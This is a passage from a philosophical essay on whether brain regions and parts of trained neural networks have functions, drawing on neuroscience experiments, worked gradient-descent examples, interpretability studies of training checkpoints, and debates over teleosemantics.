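A region's job can also depend on the signals that reach it during life. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the relay station that normally passes signals from the ear to the auditory cortex. Many cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In a later experiment, the researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they saw a light and another when they heard a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

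Something similar happens without surgery in people who have been blind from an early age. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille with their fingers. Magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt this region cause reading errors, so the activity contributes to their reading.

Neither case shows that cortex can do just anything. The ferrets' auditory cortex had to process patterns of activity spread over a sheet of cells, as it does with sound, and blind readers may use visual cortex to analyse shapes. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* describes this view, in which an area keeps its original goal when it takes on a new sense or skill. The view is attractive but hard to test unless its defenders say in advance which goal the area has, because a goal as broad as "analysing patterns" would fit almost any result.

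Faces are a better test than writing, because they have mattered to social primates for far longer. Arcaro and colleagues raised three macaques by hand while wearing welders' masks, so that the monkeys didn't see faces. The staff played with them several times a day and kept them behind a curtain in a larger monkey room, where they could hear and smell other monkeys. Four control monkeys lived with companions as usual. The face-deprived monkeys did see some pictures of faces during tests, but test sessions took up at most two hours a week and none showed faces in the first 90 days.

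By 200 days old, the control monkeys had stable face patches along a groove in the side of the brain. The deprived monkeys' responses to faces there were weak, variable or absent. When the researchers left out the spots that preferred objects and compared each monkey's scans from different days, the pattern of face responses correlated at 0.72 on average in the controls and 0.02 in the deprived monkeys. The rest of the visual system had developed almost normally. The deprived monkeys had areas selective for bodies and scenes in the usual places, and their hand areas were if anything larger than the controls', averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202.

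Arcaro and colleagues explain the usual location of face patches without an inherited face area. Monkeys are born with a map of the visual field in this part of the cortex, and some places in it receive signals mainly from the centre of gaze. Control monkeys looked at faces more than at hands even before their face patches appeared, so faces kept activating those places. The deprived monkeys looked at hands instead, which suggests that an interest in faces is learned. In a later review, *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network* (2019), Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone argue that face areas develop by the same rules as the rest of the cortex.

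A critic could say that the monkeys were born with face areas that withered from disuse. Arcaro and colleagues answer that the best evidence for this would be face areas at birth or a genetic marker for them, and that nobody had reported either. They also call the rival view "essentially unfalsifiable", which seems too strong when they have just said what would support it. Some evidence of that kind now exists. *Face detection mechanisms* describes scalp recordings of electrical activity in babies one to four days old. The recordings showed a response specific to face-like patterns, and it came partly from the cortex, though such recordings locate activity only roughly. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that people blind from birth had face-selective responses in the usual area when they explored 3D-printed faces by touch. However, these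 people could have felt real faces during their lives, so the result shows that a face area can develop without sight, but not that it can develop without any experience of faces.

The deprived monkeys also leave open whether natural selection gave face areas their function, because two accounts predict that monkeys that never see a face will lack face patches. Almost every monkey has seen faces from birth, so selection could have favoured a way of building face areas that relies on seeing them, much as muscles rely on exercise. Recognising faces would then be a selected function of face areas, even though no monkey is born with them. Alternatively, selection may have favoured only the map of the visual field and a general ability to learn, which together produce face areas in any animal that looks at faces.

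Choosing between them would require evidence that face areas could evolve separately from the rest of the visual cortex. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* cites studies in which genes contributed specifically to people's ability to recognise faces. This supports the first account slightly, but a skill can vary with people's genes even if natural selection never favoured it.

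### Functions that come from learning

A selected-effects theorist can still hold that the word form area has a function. Garson argues that selection also takes place inside the brain during an individual's life. His main example is an experiment by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for their first few months. In normal cats, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. In the deprived cats, the vast majority responded only to the eye that had stayed open.

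The covered eye seems to have lost its connections because the other eye was active, rather than from disuse alone. Kittens raised in complete darkness had used neither eye, yet they still had roughly the normal share of cells that responded to both. The connections may compete for a chemical that the receiving cell makes and that they need to survive. In support of this hypothesis, supplying the chemical artificially stops the two eyes' connections from separating into their usual bands. If so, the surviving connections outlasted the others because of what they did, and on Garson's theory they therefore have a function that is only weeks old.

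Not all learning works by selection. Some neuroscientists think that the brain mostly grows or strengthens connections in response to activity, without much competition. They point out that the number of connections in the human brain rises between birth and puberty, whereas selection should reduce it. Garson answers that growth and pruning alternate many times, so the total could rise even if selection were common. His answer leaves room for widespread selection but doesn't show how much learning is selection.

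Another difficulty is the size of the units that compete. Competition is well documented between single connections and between whole neurons, many of which die before birth. Gerald Edelman proposed that groups of 50 to 10,000 neurons also compete, but Garson knows of no well-documented case. If learning to read selects only connections, it gives functions only to connections. Anyone who attributes a function to the word form area as a whole must either show that larger groups compete or explain how the functions of many connections combine into a function for the whole area.

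Millikan's derived functions avoid this difficulty, because a region can have one without having competed with anything. A bee's dance gets its function from the mechanism that produces it, and a patch of cortex could similarly get one from an evolved learning mechanism. If that mechanism has the function of tuning cortex to whatever a person often needs to recognise, then a schoolchild's word form area has the function of recognising words.

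Garson objects that the word form area could get its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating or for tracking regularities of any kind, and he sees no obvious way to decide between them. One could answer that all three descriptions are correct at different levels of detail, but they differ on what counts as a malfunction. An injury might leave the region able to tell words apart but cut it off from the areas that handle speech. The region would then still do its job if that job is to recognise shapes, but not if it is to help people communicate.

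The two theories also differ over addiction. Normally a reward causes the brain to release dopamine, which strengthens the connections behind whatever the animal just did. Some drugs cause the release directly. Garson and David Papineau argue that the strengthened connections then have the function of making the user seek the drug, and that this function can't come from the evolved learning system, since that system was not working normally. Roloff replies that a product can have a derived function even if the mechanism that made it worked only approximately as it normally does. Otherwise a false belief, which also comes from a process that has gone partly wrong, would not count as a belief.

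On both theories, learning can confer functions, so premise 2 would have to be that natural selection *or learning* shaped brain regions for what they do. The revised premise is easier to defend, because it covers the word form area and doesn't depend on how face areas arise. But it removes the simple contrast between brains, which evolved, and networks, which did not. Anyone who still denies that networks have functions must find a relevant difference between learning and training.

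One could instead insist that only natural selection gives things their functions. This view is consistent, but neuroscientists who held it would have to give up the claim that the word form area is for reading, and they could not be confident that face areas are for processing faces either.

### Whether models need the right history

In *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?* the philosopher Lotem Elber-Dorozko argues that history matters to researchers who want to know *how* a brain does something, though she takes no side on what functions are. Many such researchers now train a network to perform a task and compare its activity with that of neurons. Yamins and his colleagues, for example, trained a network to sort photographs into eight categories, such as cars and faces, and used it to predict the responses of cells in the visual cortex of monkeys. Elber-Dorozko thinks this method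 is likely to reveal how the brain works only if the task matches a capacity with its own distinct evolutionary or developmental history.

She imagines a scientist who sees a light bulb for the first time, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator as a model of it. The radiator heats at least as well as the bulb, and both warm up when connected to electricity, but it is a bad model because the bulb produces heat through a mechanism designed to produce light. She applies the same reasoning to chess. The computer Deep Blue rivalled human champions, but people play chess with abilities that evolved for other things, so it would be astonishing if their brains worked like a machine designed only for chess.

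Object recognition is less clear. Recognising things surely helped our ancestors, but they did it in moving scenes and in order to act, whereas the photographs in Yamins's study showed objects against unrelated backgrounds. A useful ability also need not have its own evolved mechanism. Our ancestors benefited from telling fruit from stones, and on a selected-effects theory this may count as a function, but nobody thinks they evolved a mechanism just for that. This also affects premise 2, because a true claim about what selection favoured may still describe too small a part of what a region evolved to do.

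Elber-Dorozko argues that data from the brain may not settle which model is right without regard to the brain's history, because such data can fit a wrong model. She and Yonatan Loewenstein simulated a decision-maker that never calculated the options' values, yet standard analyses of its activity found signs of them. She adds that we would not be convinced that the brain was calculating the position of Mars relative to Neptune even if a model of that calculation predicted 99% of the variation in neurons' activity. She does accept that such a close fit would normally be strong evidence about a capacity's history as well as its mechanism.

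Some philosophers hold that what a system computes depends only on its current properties, so an accidental double of a person would compute the same things as that person. Elber-Dorozko grants that they may be right in principle, but says that such doubles practically never occur. The history of the brains that scientists study is a useful guide to their mechanisms. Scientists often don't know the details of that history, but they know enough to say that brains did not evolve for chess or stock trading.

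She also accepts that trained networks are better models than their predecessors, and suggests that researchers should claim less for them. Yamins and his colleagues might say, for instance, that their network models only the first quick pass of signals through the visual system. Cao and Yamins suggest that a hard enough task leaves few ways of solving it. She offers chess as a counterexample but regards the general question as open.

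The light bulb example shows that a model built for the wrong job can mislead. It doesn't show that the scientist has to know the right job first, because she could also take the bulb apart and find the glowing wire. Elber-Dorozko would say that this makes the scientist's work much harder, which is plausible for something as complicated as a brain.

Reading is a harder case for her than chess. She quotes the philosopher Edouard Machery, who says that reading depends on modules that evolved for other reasons, and she suggests that this is why neuroscientists rarely compare the brain with models built to read. But her condition also allows for a distinct *developmental* history, and reading seems to have one, since children practise it for years and part of their cortex comes to respond specifically to words. By her standard, a network trained to read could therefore be a reasonable model of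 a reader's brain, and probably a better one if it was trained to recognise objects and speech before written words.

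## Whether training gives parts of a network functions

If learning to read can give a patch of cortex a function, training might do the same for part of a network. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, group evolution, learning in the brain and the training of networks together. They argue that all three blindly fit a huge number of parts to the world, without any model of its underlying rules, and that people then mistake the result for elegant design.

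Both sides can use this comparison. If training and evolution are the same kind of process, it is hard to see why only evolution should give parts functions. The blindness of training doesn't rule functions out, since natural selection is blind too and selected-effects theorists built their theories on it. But Hasson and colleagues also give a reason to doubt neat descriptions of what the parts do. They discuss FaceNet, a network that turns a photograph of a face into 128 numbers, and warn that the structure of those numbers mostly reflects the faces in the training data. This warning affects how researchers should describe functions, but whether training gives parts any functions depends on how training works.

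### Selection and gradient descent compared

Natural selection works on inherited differences among the animals in a population. Some animals leave more offspring than others, and the next generation carries more copies of the successful animals' genes. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights of a single network together, rather than trying out rival versions and keeping the best. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, whereas each step of gradient descent goes in a direction that lowers the loss on the current data.

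Genes last because organisms copy them, whereas a weight lasts because the training program keeps it and revises its value. Weights therefore have no lineage, unless each step's version counts as a descendant of the one before.

Credit also reaches the parts differently. Selection acts on whole organisms, so a gene for sharper sight spreads only if its carriers leave more offspring, everything considered. A slightly harmful gene can spread because it sits beside a useful one. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, which separates their effects over many generations, but only roughly. In gradient descent, each weight changes according to its own effect on the loss. Take a weight $w_i$ that carries a unit's activity $a_i$ straight to the output, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. The change in the weight is then proportional to

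$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{E}[e\,a_i]$$

where $e$ is the current error (the target minus the output) and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The weight grows if the unit tends to be active when the output is too low. This looks more like a process that confers functions than natural selection does, because the weight grows on account of what this particular unit can do for the output. The formula describes only the effect of a small change, however, and only while all the other weights stay as they are.

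Selection and gradient descent can train the same network to the same level of performance. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, used each method to train a network to balance a pole on a moving platform. For selection, they bred a population of networks by copying the weights of the best performers and adding random noise. Both methods produced networks that kept the pole up for the maximum of 1,000 time steps in every test. The two networks usually pushed the platform the same way in a given situation, though the overall spread of their responses differed. On another task, learning the attributes of various items, networks trained by either method learned broad categories (plants and animals) before narrower ones (birds and fish). Midler and Pan Vazquez did not compare individual units, so their results don't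 show whether the parts came to do the same jobs.

They also tried a combination closer to biology. Each network learned by gradient descent during its own "life", and its score after learning determined its chance of having offspring, but the offspring inherited only the weights it had started with. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the attributes task before learning than at the start, but selection had improved their ability to learn it. They needed 148 rounds of training, compared with 1,597 for networks without this ancestry. An ordinary network has no such ancestry, so unlike a brain it can't get derived functions from an evolved ability to learn.

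### A part that gains a role and loses it

A very small network shows what gradient descent does to a part over time. It has two units. The activity of one is $x_1$ and the activity of the other is $x_2$, and both quantities have a mean of zero, a variance of one and a correlation of 0.8. The output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the target is simply $x_1$, so the ideal weights are 1 and 0. Training changes only these two weights, which both start at zero. The loss is

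$$L = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1 - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2\big] = \tfrac12\big[(1-w_1)^2 + w_2^2 - 1.6\,(1-w_1)\,w_2\big]$$

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights follow

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = (1-w_1) - 0.8\,w_2, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 0.8\,(1-w_1) - w_2$$

and the solution is

$$w_1(t) = 1 - \tfrac12\big(e^{-0.2t} + e^{-1.8t}\big), \qquad w_2(t) = \tfrac12\big(e^{-0.2t} - e^{-1.8t}\big)$$

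At first both weights grow, because $x_2$ is a fair substitute for $x_1$. As $w_1$ approaches 1, less error remains for $x_2$ to correct, and using it starts to add error. The weight $w_2$ peaks near 0.34 at $t \approx 1.37$ and then decays to zero.

| Time | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Loss | Loss after removing the $x_2$ unit | Loss of a network that never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.115 | 0.215 | 0.184 |
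| 1.37 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.032 | 0.089 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0068 | 0.0169 | 0.00002 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0 |

At its peak, the $x_2$ unit has a real role, and removing it almost triples the loss. By $t = 20$, the unit is a vestige, and removing it makes almost no difference. It still responds to $x_2$ exactly as it did at the start, so a researcher who recorded only its responses would not notice the change.

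Gradients and ablation can give different estimates of a part's importance. When $w_2$ peaks, its gradient is zero, but removing the unit then would raise the loss a lot. Training afterwards shrinks the weight, even though the network would still do worse without the unit. The unit's apparent importance also depends on whether the increase in loss is reported as a ratio or a difference. Late in training, removing the unit still multiplies the loss by about 2.5, but the loss is by then so small that the absolute increase is tiny.

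The last column of the table shows that the $x_2$ unit helps the network only early in training. At $t \approx 1.37$, a network that had never had the unit would have the same loss, and after that its loss would be lower. The $x_2$ unit produces part of the output, which slows the growth of $w_1$. At $t = 5$ the network depends on the unit, even though its loss would be lower if it had never had it.

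The example is less like an emu's wing than it seems. Selection for flight helped to shape the wing's structure, but training never shaped the unit's response to $x_2$, because the unit's incoming weights were fixed. The response persists only because nothing removes it. If training also adjusted the incoming weights, the response could exist because it was once useful, and the comparison with the wing would be closer.

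### Whether weights form a population

Garson holds that a part gets a new function only if it outlasts others in a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. A network's weights all change in response to one error signal, and it is debatable whether this makes them such a population.

The weights in the two-unit network do seem to affect each other's growth. Each weight appears in the other's equation, and the growth of $w_1$ first slows the growth of $w_2$ and then reverses it. The only pair of weights interacts, so the linkage is 1. More generally, when two weights carry activities $a_i$ and $a_j$ to the same output, the growth of one changes the push on the other in proportion to $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$. When units respond to overlapping things, the growth of one unit's weight therefore limits the growth of the others, because it leaves less error for them to reduce.

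The first objection is that weights can share an error signal without interacting. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were uncorrelated, the equations would become $dw_1/dt = 1 - w_1$ and $dw_2/dt = -w_2$. Each weight would then change independently of the other, like scattered rocks under the same waves, even though the program computes both changes from the same error. Weights can also grow together, as $w_1$ and $w_2$ do until $t \approx 1.37$, unlike the rival contacts on the newborn rat's muscle fibre. Finally, a losing weight stays in the network and could grow again if the data changed, whereas a losing contact disappears.

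It is not a serious problem that weights can grow together, since Garson allows members of a population to affect one another by cooperating as well as by competing. The survival of losing weights is a bigger problem. If we take retention literally, gradient descent selects nothing, and only pruning, in which engineers delete small weights, is a kind of selection. It seems fairer to say that a weight has lost out once its value is close to zero, because a connection with no strength affects nothing. On this reading, small groups of weights from units with overlapping responses can meet the population condition, while a whole layer probably can't, just as CA1 can't. Weights would then have functions, but extending those functions to units or attention heads would take a further argument, as it does to get from single nerve connections to a region of cortex.

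### Weight decay as maintenance

A modern-history theorist needs evidence that a part's usefulness has recently kept it in place. In gradient descent, a weight with no effect on the loss simply keeps its value. The wiring into the $x_2$ unit would do so even if training could change it, because once $w_2$ has reached zero, nothing about the unit's response affects the output. Many training procedures, however, include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

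$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \lambda w\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. An idle weight now loses a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of its value at every step. A weight can settle at a nonzero value only if $-\partial L/\partial w = \lambda w$, which means the loss pushes it away from zero as hard as the decay pulls it back. This resembles maintenance by selection against harmful mutations.

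Weight decay also gives "recent" a meaning in Griffiths's test, because it sets how fast a useless part regresses. An idle weight halves in about $0.69/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is about 23,000 steps when $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. If both values stayed constant for 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia-1b's run, a weight that was idle throughout would end at just over 1% of its original value. Engineers usually reduce $\eta$ towards the end of training, so parts that become idle late would fade more slowly.

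But weight decay changes which parts are useful. When it acts on the two-unit network with $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights settle at about 0.81 and 0.14, and the $x_2$ unit never becomes a vestige. The decay is equivalent to a penalty on the squares of the weights, and this penalty is smaller when two similar units share the work than when one does it all. Removing the $x_2$ unit would raise the loss from 0.0068 to 0.0186, yet a network trained with the same decay but without that unit would reach a loss of 0.0041. A network therefore depends on a weight that survives decay, but may perform worse than it would have if trained without that weight. Weight decay could still be a counterpart of maintenance, since natural selection can also maintain a part that other parts have come to depend on. But the decay itself may explain the weight's survival as much as the task does.

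### Looking at a network's history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks that researchers pay too little attention to this history. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she applies the label "creationism" to methods that examine only the finished network. Such methods, she argues, make it hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story, and she offers four biological comparisons for a feature that looks important:

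- It may be a vestige, like the human tailbone.
- It may depend on something that came earlier, as a complex eye depends on simple light sensing.
- It may be in competition with another feature, as sharp vision matters less to an animal with a strong sense of smell.
- It may be a side effect that never did anything, like much of our DNA.

Early in training, language models mostly reproduce which words tend to follow one another, and they show grammatical patterns only later. So a researcher could easily mistake a leftover from the early stage for a key part of the finished model.

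Saphra advises repeating any analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. In a case from her own work, her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times from different random starting points, and the finished models fell into clusters that handled new examples differently. The researchers suspected that each run had become trapped in its cluster, but one cluster might have been an earlier stage of the other, in which case some runs were only slower. The finished models alone could not settle this. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, though some other models did move to the better cluster.

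She does not claim that history answers everything. Causal claims still need interventions, and a researcher can establish that a unit responds to some property without looking at training. A researcher can also show that a part is idle now by removing it, but can't tell from the final state whether it was ever useful. In the two-unit network, $w_2$ ends at zero whether the correlation is 0.8 or 0, but the unit contributed during training only when the correlation was 0.8.

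In a later interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that most researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. Some units in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Preventing these units from forming improves the classifier, so she suggests that they may be vestiges or may even hold the network back. The improvement is better evidence that they hold the network back than that they are vestiges. At $t = 5$, the network with the $x_2$ unit does worse than one that never had it, but still relies on the unit.

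She also doubts that removing a unit from a finished model is enough to show what the unit does, because the unit may interact strongly with many other parts. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together. She and her colleagues saw something like this in a language model that fills in missing words. The model got much better at some difficult points of grammar immediately after a particular internal structure appeared. Such close timing is good evidence that the structure is not a vestige of an earlier stage, but the structure and the ability could also have a common cause. To help address this, she compares many training runs to see whether the two vary together. These methods are hard to apply because companies rarely release checkpoints, and they hardly ever release more than one run of a large model.

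### When features form and fade

The Pythia models are an exception, because their developers published 154 checkpoints for each. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used 32 of them to follow features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Their tool was a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that recodes the activity of one layer at all 32 checkpoints as a single shared list of features. If $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on a given piece of text, the crosscoder rebuilds the layer's activity at checkpoint $\theta$ as

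$$\hat a^{\theta} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\theta} + b^{\theta}$$

where $d_i^\theta$ is a list of numbers specific to that checkpoint. Training the crosscoder involves a penalty that pushes $d_i^\theta$ towards zero wherever the feature isn't needed. The length of $d_i^\theta$ therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at that point in training.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random network before training, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. These are a mild real-life version of Millikan's accidental double, since they respond to something in the text but no past success explains why. The rest started to form mainly around step 1,000. Before that, the model seems to have learned little more than how often single words and pairs of words occur.

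Simpler features tended to appear earlier. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that help the model continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This fits Saphra's idea of dependency, because earlier research had found that continuing repeated sequences relies on the mechanism for looking back one token. Overall, the link between complexity and late appearance was modest, with a correlation of 0.31 across 100 features that another language model had rated for complexity.

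Once formed, most features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This figure understates their persistence because Ge and colleagues sampled the early stages more densely. Only 21 of their 32 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present at 66% of all the checkpoints. Vestiges that fade completely therefore seem uncommon among features that form during training. But a feature can persist without remaining useful, as the response to $x_2$ illustrates.

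For subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first in training, and features for the phrase between the subject and the verb came later. Three features that mark this phrase or its end each contributed most to the right verb at different points in training. Together with the shift between attention heads that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b, this suggests that a function often moves from one part of a network to another during training. The features that no longer contributed most may still have contributed, so they were not necessarily vestiges.

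In the same study, most features changed direction so sharply around step 1,000 that the old $d_i$ and the new one were almost at right angles. The crosscoder treats the two directions as one feature because they respond to the same text. A theorist who requires copying could object that the later feature shares little with the earlier one except what it responds to. Someone who thinks functions come from retention faces the same difficulty, because it is unclear what the network has retained.

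### Philosophers on training as selection

Much of the philosophical debate about functions in networks is about representation. According to teleosemantics, what an internal state represents depends on its function. A state in a frog's brain represents flies, for example, if its function is to carry information about flies. A talk abstract from Umeå University says that the theory has had some success with artificial networks and cites Nicholas Shea, Cameron Buckner and Gualtiero Piccinini. Shea's version is especially easy to extend to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that he relaxes many of the theory's evolutionary commitments and that learning from feedback can be enough to stabilise a function.

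In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make the fullest argument that training gives parts of a network functions. They describe training as a form of selection that stabilises the roles of a model's internal states. In their view, predicting the next token is only the model's "proximate" function, and its internal states can also have "ultimate" functions that concern the world. They think this is clearest in preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare the model's answers. If judges ranked pairs of answers only by truthfulness, and training made the more truthful answer in each pair more probable, then training would strengthen certain internal states because they carry information about the facts.

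Critics mostly accept that training selects something but dispute what it selects for. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that the features of a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than facts. This is a good objection to the example of the truthful answers, because the training procedure receives the judges' rankings, not the facts. Where the judges are wrong, training strengthens states that match their mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that competent judges are usually right, so states that track the facts still do well overall. But then most of the training history fits both the claim that training selected states for tracking the facts and the claim that it selected them for tracking the judges' beliefs.

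In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Fintan Mallory reaches a similar conclusion about word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which simple language models encode words. Mallory argues that they describe the contexts in which words appear. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to the whole approach. He says teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that had to feed and flee, and loses that credibility when the standard of success is good language. His objection may be fair about meaning, but it is less persuasive about functions in general, because a part can have a function that concerns only language, such as detecting plural subjects.

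*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes an account of functions that doesn't depend on history. On this account, a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for something, such as answering factual questions. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, Roman concrete resists seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that stop cracks. According to the abstract, forming those plates is the minerals' function, even though the Romans didn't know about them. The paper replies to Hurshman (2024), who argues that engineers' intentions can't give functions to the components of opaque networks, because the engineers have no beliefs about how those components work.

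The proposal suits researchers who want to know why a chatbot makes mistakes in use, whatever its training rewarded. It also implies that the $x_2$ unit would have no function at the end of training, a conclusion that doesn't depend on the unit's history. Oddly, a component's function could change when the network's owner puts the network to a new use, even if nothing inside the network has changed.

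Malfunction is a bigger problem. The proposal's main advantage over Cummins's theory is supposed to be that components can fail, since the whole system has a job it ought to do. But a component has a deployment function only if it contributes to that job, and a broken component may contribute nothing. According to the abstract, such a component fails to make its "characteristic" contribution. To know what was characteristic, one would have to look at an undamaged copy of the network, or at what the component did before the damage, which reintroduces some history.

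## What a reconstruction or prediction loss settles about a network's parts

The strongest form of premise 3 relies on the fact that two networks with the same outputs have the same reconstruction or prediction loss, however much they differ internally.

Fitness doesn't assign functions to parts either. It depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, with no separate score for how well its area MT detects motion. If a score for the whole could never give functions to parts, brain regions would have none. A defender of premise 3 therefore needs another difference between loss and fitness. One candidate is that fitness depends directly on what happens inside the animal. If two animals behave identically but one has a brain that uses less energy, that animal needs less food and will probably leave more offspring. A plain reconstruction loss has no comparable term for what happens inside the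 network. How much this matters depends on how many internal arrangements produce the same outputs, which can be worked out exactly for one simple network.

### A network whose units could encode almost anything

An autoencoder turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In a linear autoencoder the units have no nonlinear function, so the encoder is a matrix $E$ and the decoder is a matrix $D$. An input $x$ becomes the code $h = Ex$, a list of $k$ numbers with one for each unit, and the output is $\hat x = DEx$. Now take any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $R$, and replace $E$ with $RE$ and $D$ with $DR^{-1}$:

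$$(DR^{-1})(RE)\,x = DEx$$

Every output stays the same, and so does the loss, but the code is now $Rh$ instead of $h$.

Suppose a set of images varies in only two ways, in overall brightness $b$ and in the difference $c$ between the left and right halves. One network might have a unit that carries $b$ and another that carries $c$. In a second network, the two units might carry $b + c$ and $b - c$, and the decoder would recover $b$ and $c$ by halving the sum and the difference of their activities. The loss is the same for both networks, so it can't explain why a researcher would find a brightness unit in the first and none in the second.

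According to *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019), the best code of $k$ numbers keeps the $k$ directions in which the data vary most, known as the principal directions, but any invertible mixture of them works equally well. So the loss explains what the layer as a whole encodes, but not what any single unit encodes. For this network, premise 3 is right about units but wrong about the layer.

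A penalty on the squares of the weights removes some of the freedom. With one input number and one unit, the encoder and decoder are single weights $e$ and $d$, and any pair with $de = 1$ rebuilds the input perfectly, including $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. If the loss for an input $x$ becomes $x^2(1 - de)^2 + \lambda(e^2 + d^2)$, with $\lambda$ smaller than $x^2$, the best weights satisfy

$$e = d, \qquad de = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{x^2}$$

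and only their shared sign remains free. With more units, Kunin and colleagues show that the penalty reduces the permitted matrices $R$ from all the invertible ones to rotations and reflections. These leave the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so single units can still carry arbitrary mixtures.

*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proves the stronger result that the remaining rotations disappear when each unit has a different penalty. The unit with the smallest penalty then encodes the direction in which the data vary most. This loss determines what each unit encodes, but only because someone chose to penalize the units differently.

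### Features that single out units

A penalty on activity can single out individual units even if it treats all units alike. Suppose an input has the code $(1, 0)$. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$, and if the decoder rotates it back, the reconstruction is unchanged. The sum of the squared activities is 1 in both cases, but the sum of the absolute activities rises from 1 to 1.41. A penalty on absolute activity is therefore lower for the first code for this input.

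For an input whose original code was $(0.71, 0.71)$, a rotation could instead lower the penalty. The arrangement with the lowest total penalty depends on the data. If two features of the data usually occur separately, the penalty is lower when each has its own unit. If the data form a perfectly round cloud, the penalty is the same for every rotation. The penalty is therefore most informative about units when the data have structure that the units can line up with.

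Most real networks also have nonlinear units, which limit the freedom even without an added penalty. A common choice sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values alone, so it turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(1.41, 0)$, which the nonlinearity leaves alone, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$, so the two networks no longer compute the same thing. We can still swap two units, or double a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights, without changing what the network computes.

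The training procedure can matter too. Rotating the starting code of a linear autoencoder rotates every later step of plain gradient descent in the same way, so plain gradient descent favours no particular set of units. The optimiser Adam rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. A rotation mixes the weights and changes this rescaling, so the choice of units affects the course of training. We can't tell from this alone what the units will encode.

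Dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training, can have the opposite effect to a penalty on absolute activity. Suppose the data vary in two independent directions, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and training switches off each of two units one time in ten, scaling up the remaining units' outputs to compensate. If each unit carries one direction, dropout adds 1.11 to the average squared error. If each carries a suitably scaled mixture of both, it adds only 0.89. Dropout favours the mixture here because losing one unit then does less harm.

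These features can explain why a network contains units of a certain kind, but usually not why unit 17 is one of them, since a network with units 17 and 18 swapped would do equally well. This is a small concession to premise 3, because we can also explain why V1 has cells for vertical edges without explaining why a particular cell is one and its neighbour isn't.

### Sparse coding and the visual cortex

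The best-known explanation of this kind concerns V1. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated a small image $I(x, y)$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$, each multiplied by the activity $a_i$ of one unit. Their procedure minimised

$$C = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

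The first term is a reconstruction loss, and the second is a penalty on activity, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight, $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $S$ is a function such as $|x|$ or $\log(1 + x^2)$. The penalty makes the code sparse, meaning only a few units are strongly active for any one image.

The training data came from ten photographs of nature in the American northwest, filtered to even out coarse and fine detail and cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches. For each patch, the program first found the activities that minimised $C$ with the patterns held fixed. After every 100 patches, it changed the patterns slightly by gradient descent. It also kept all the units' activities equally variable, since otherwise it could have lowered $C$ just by shrinking the activities and enlarging the patterns. The 192 patterns started random and settled after about 400,000 patches.

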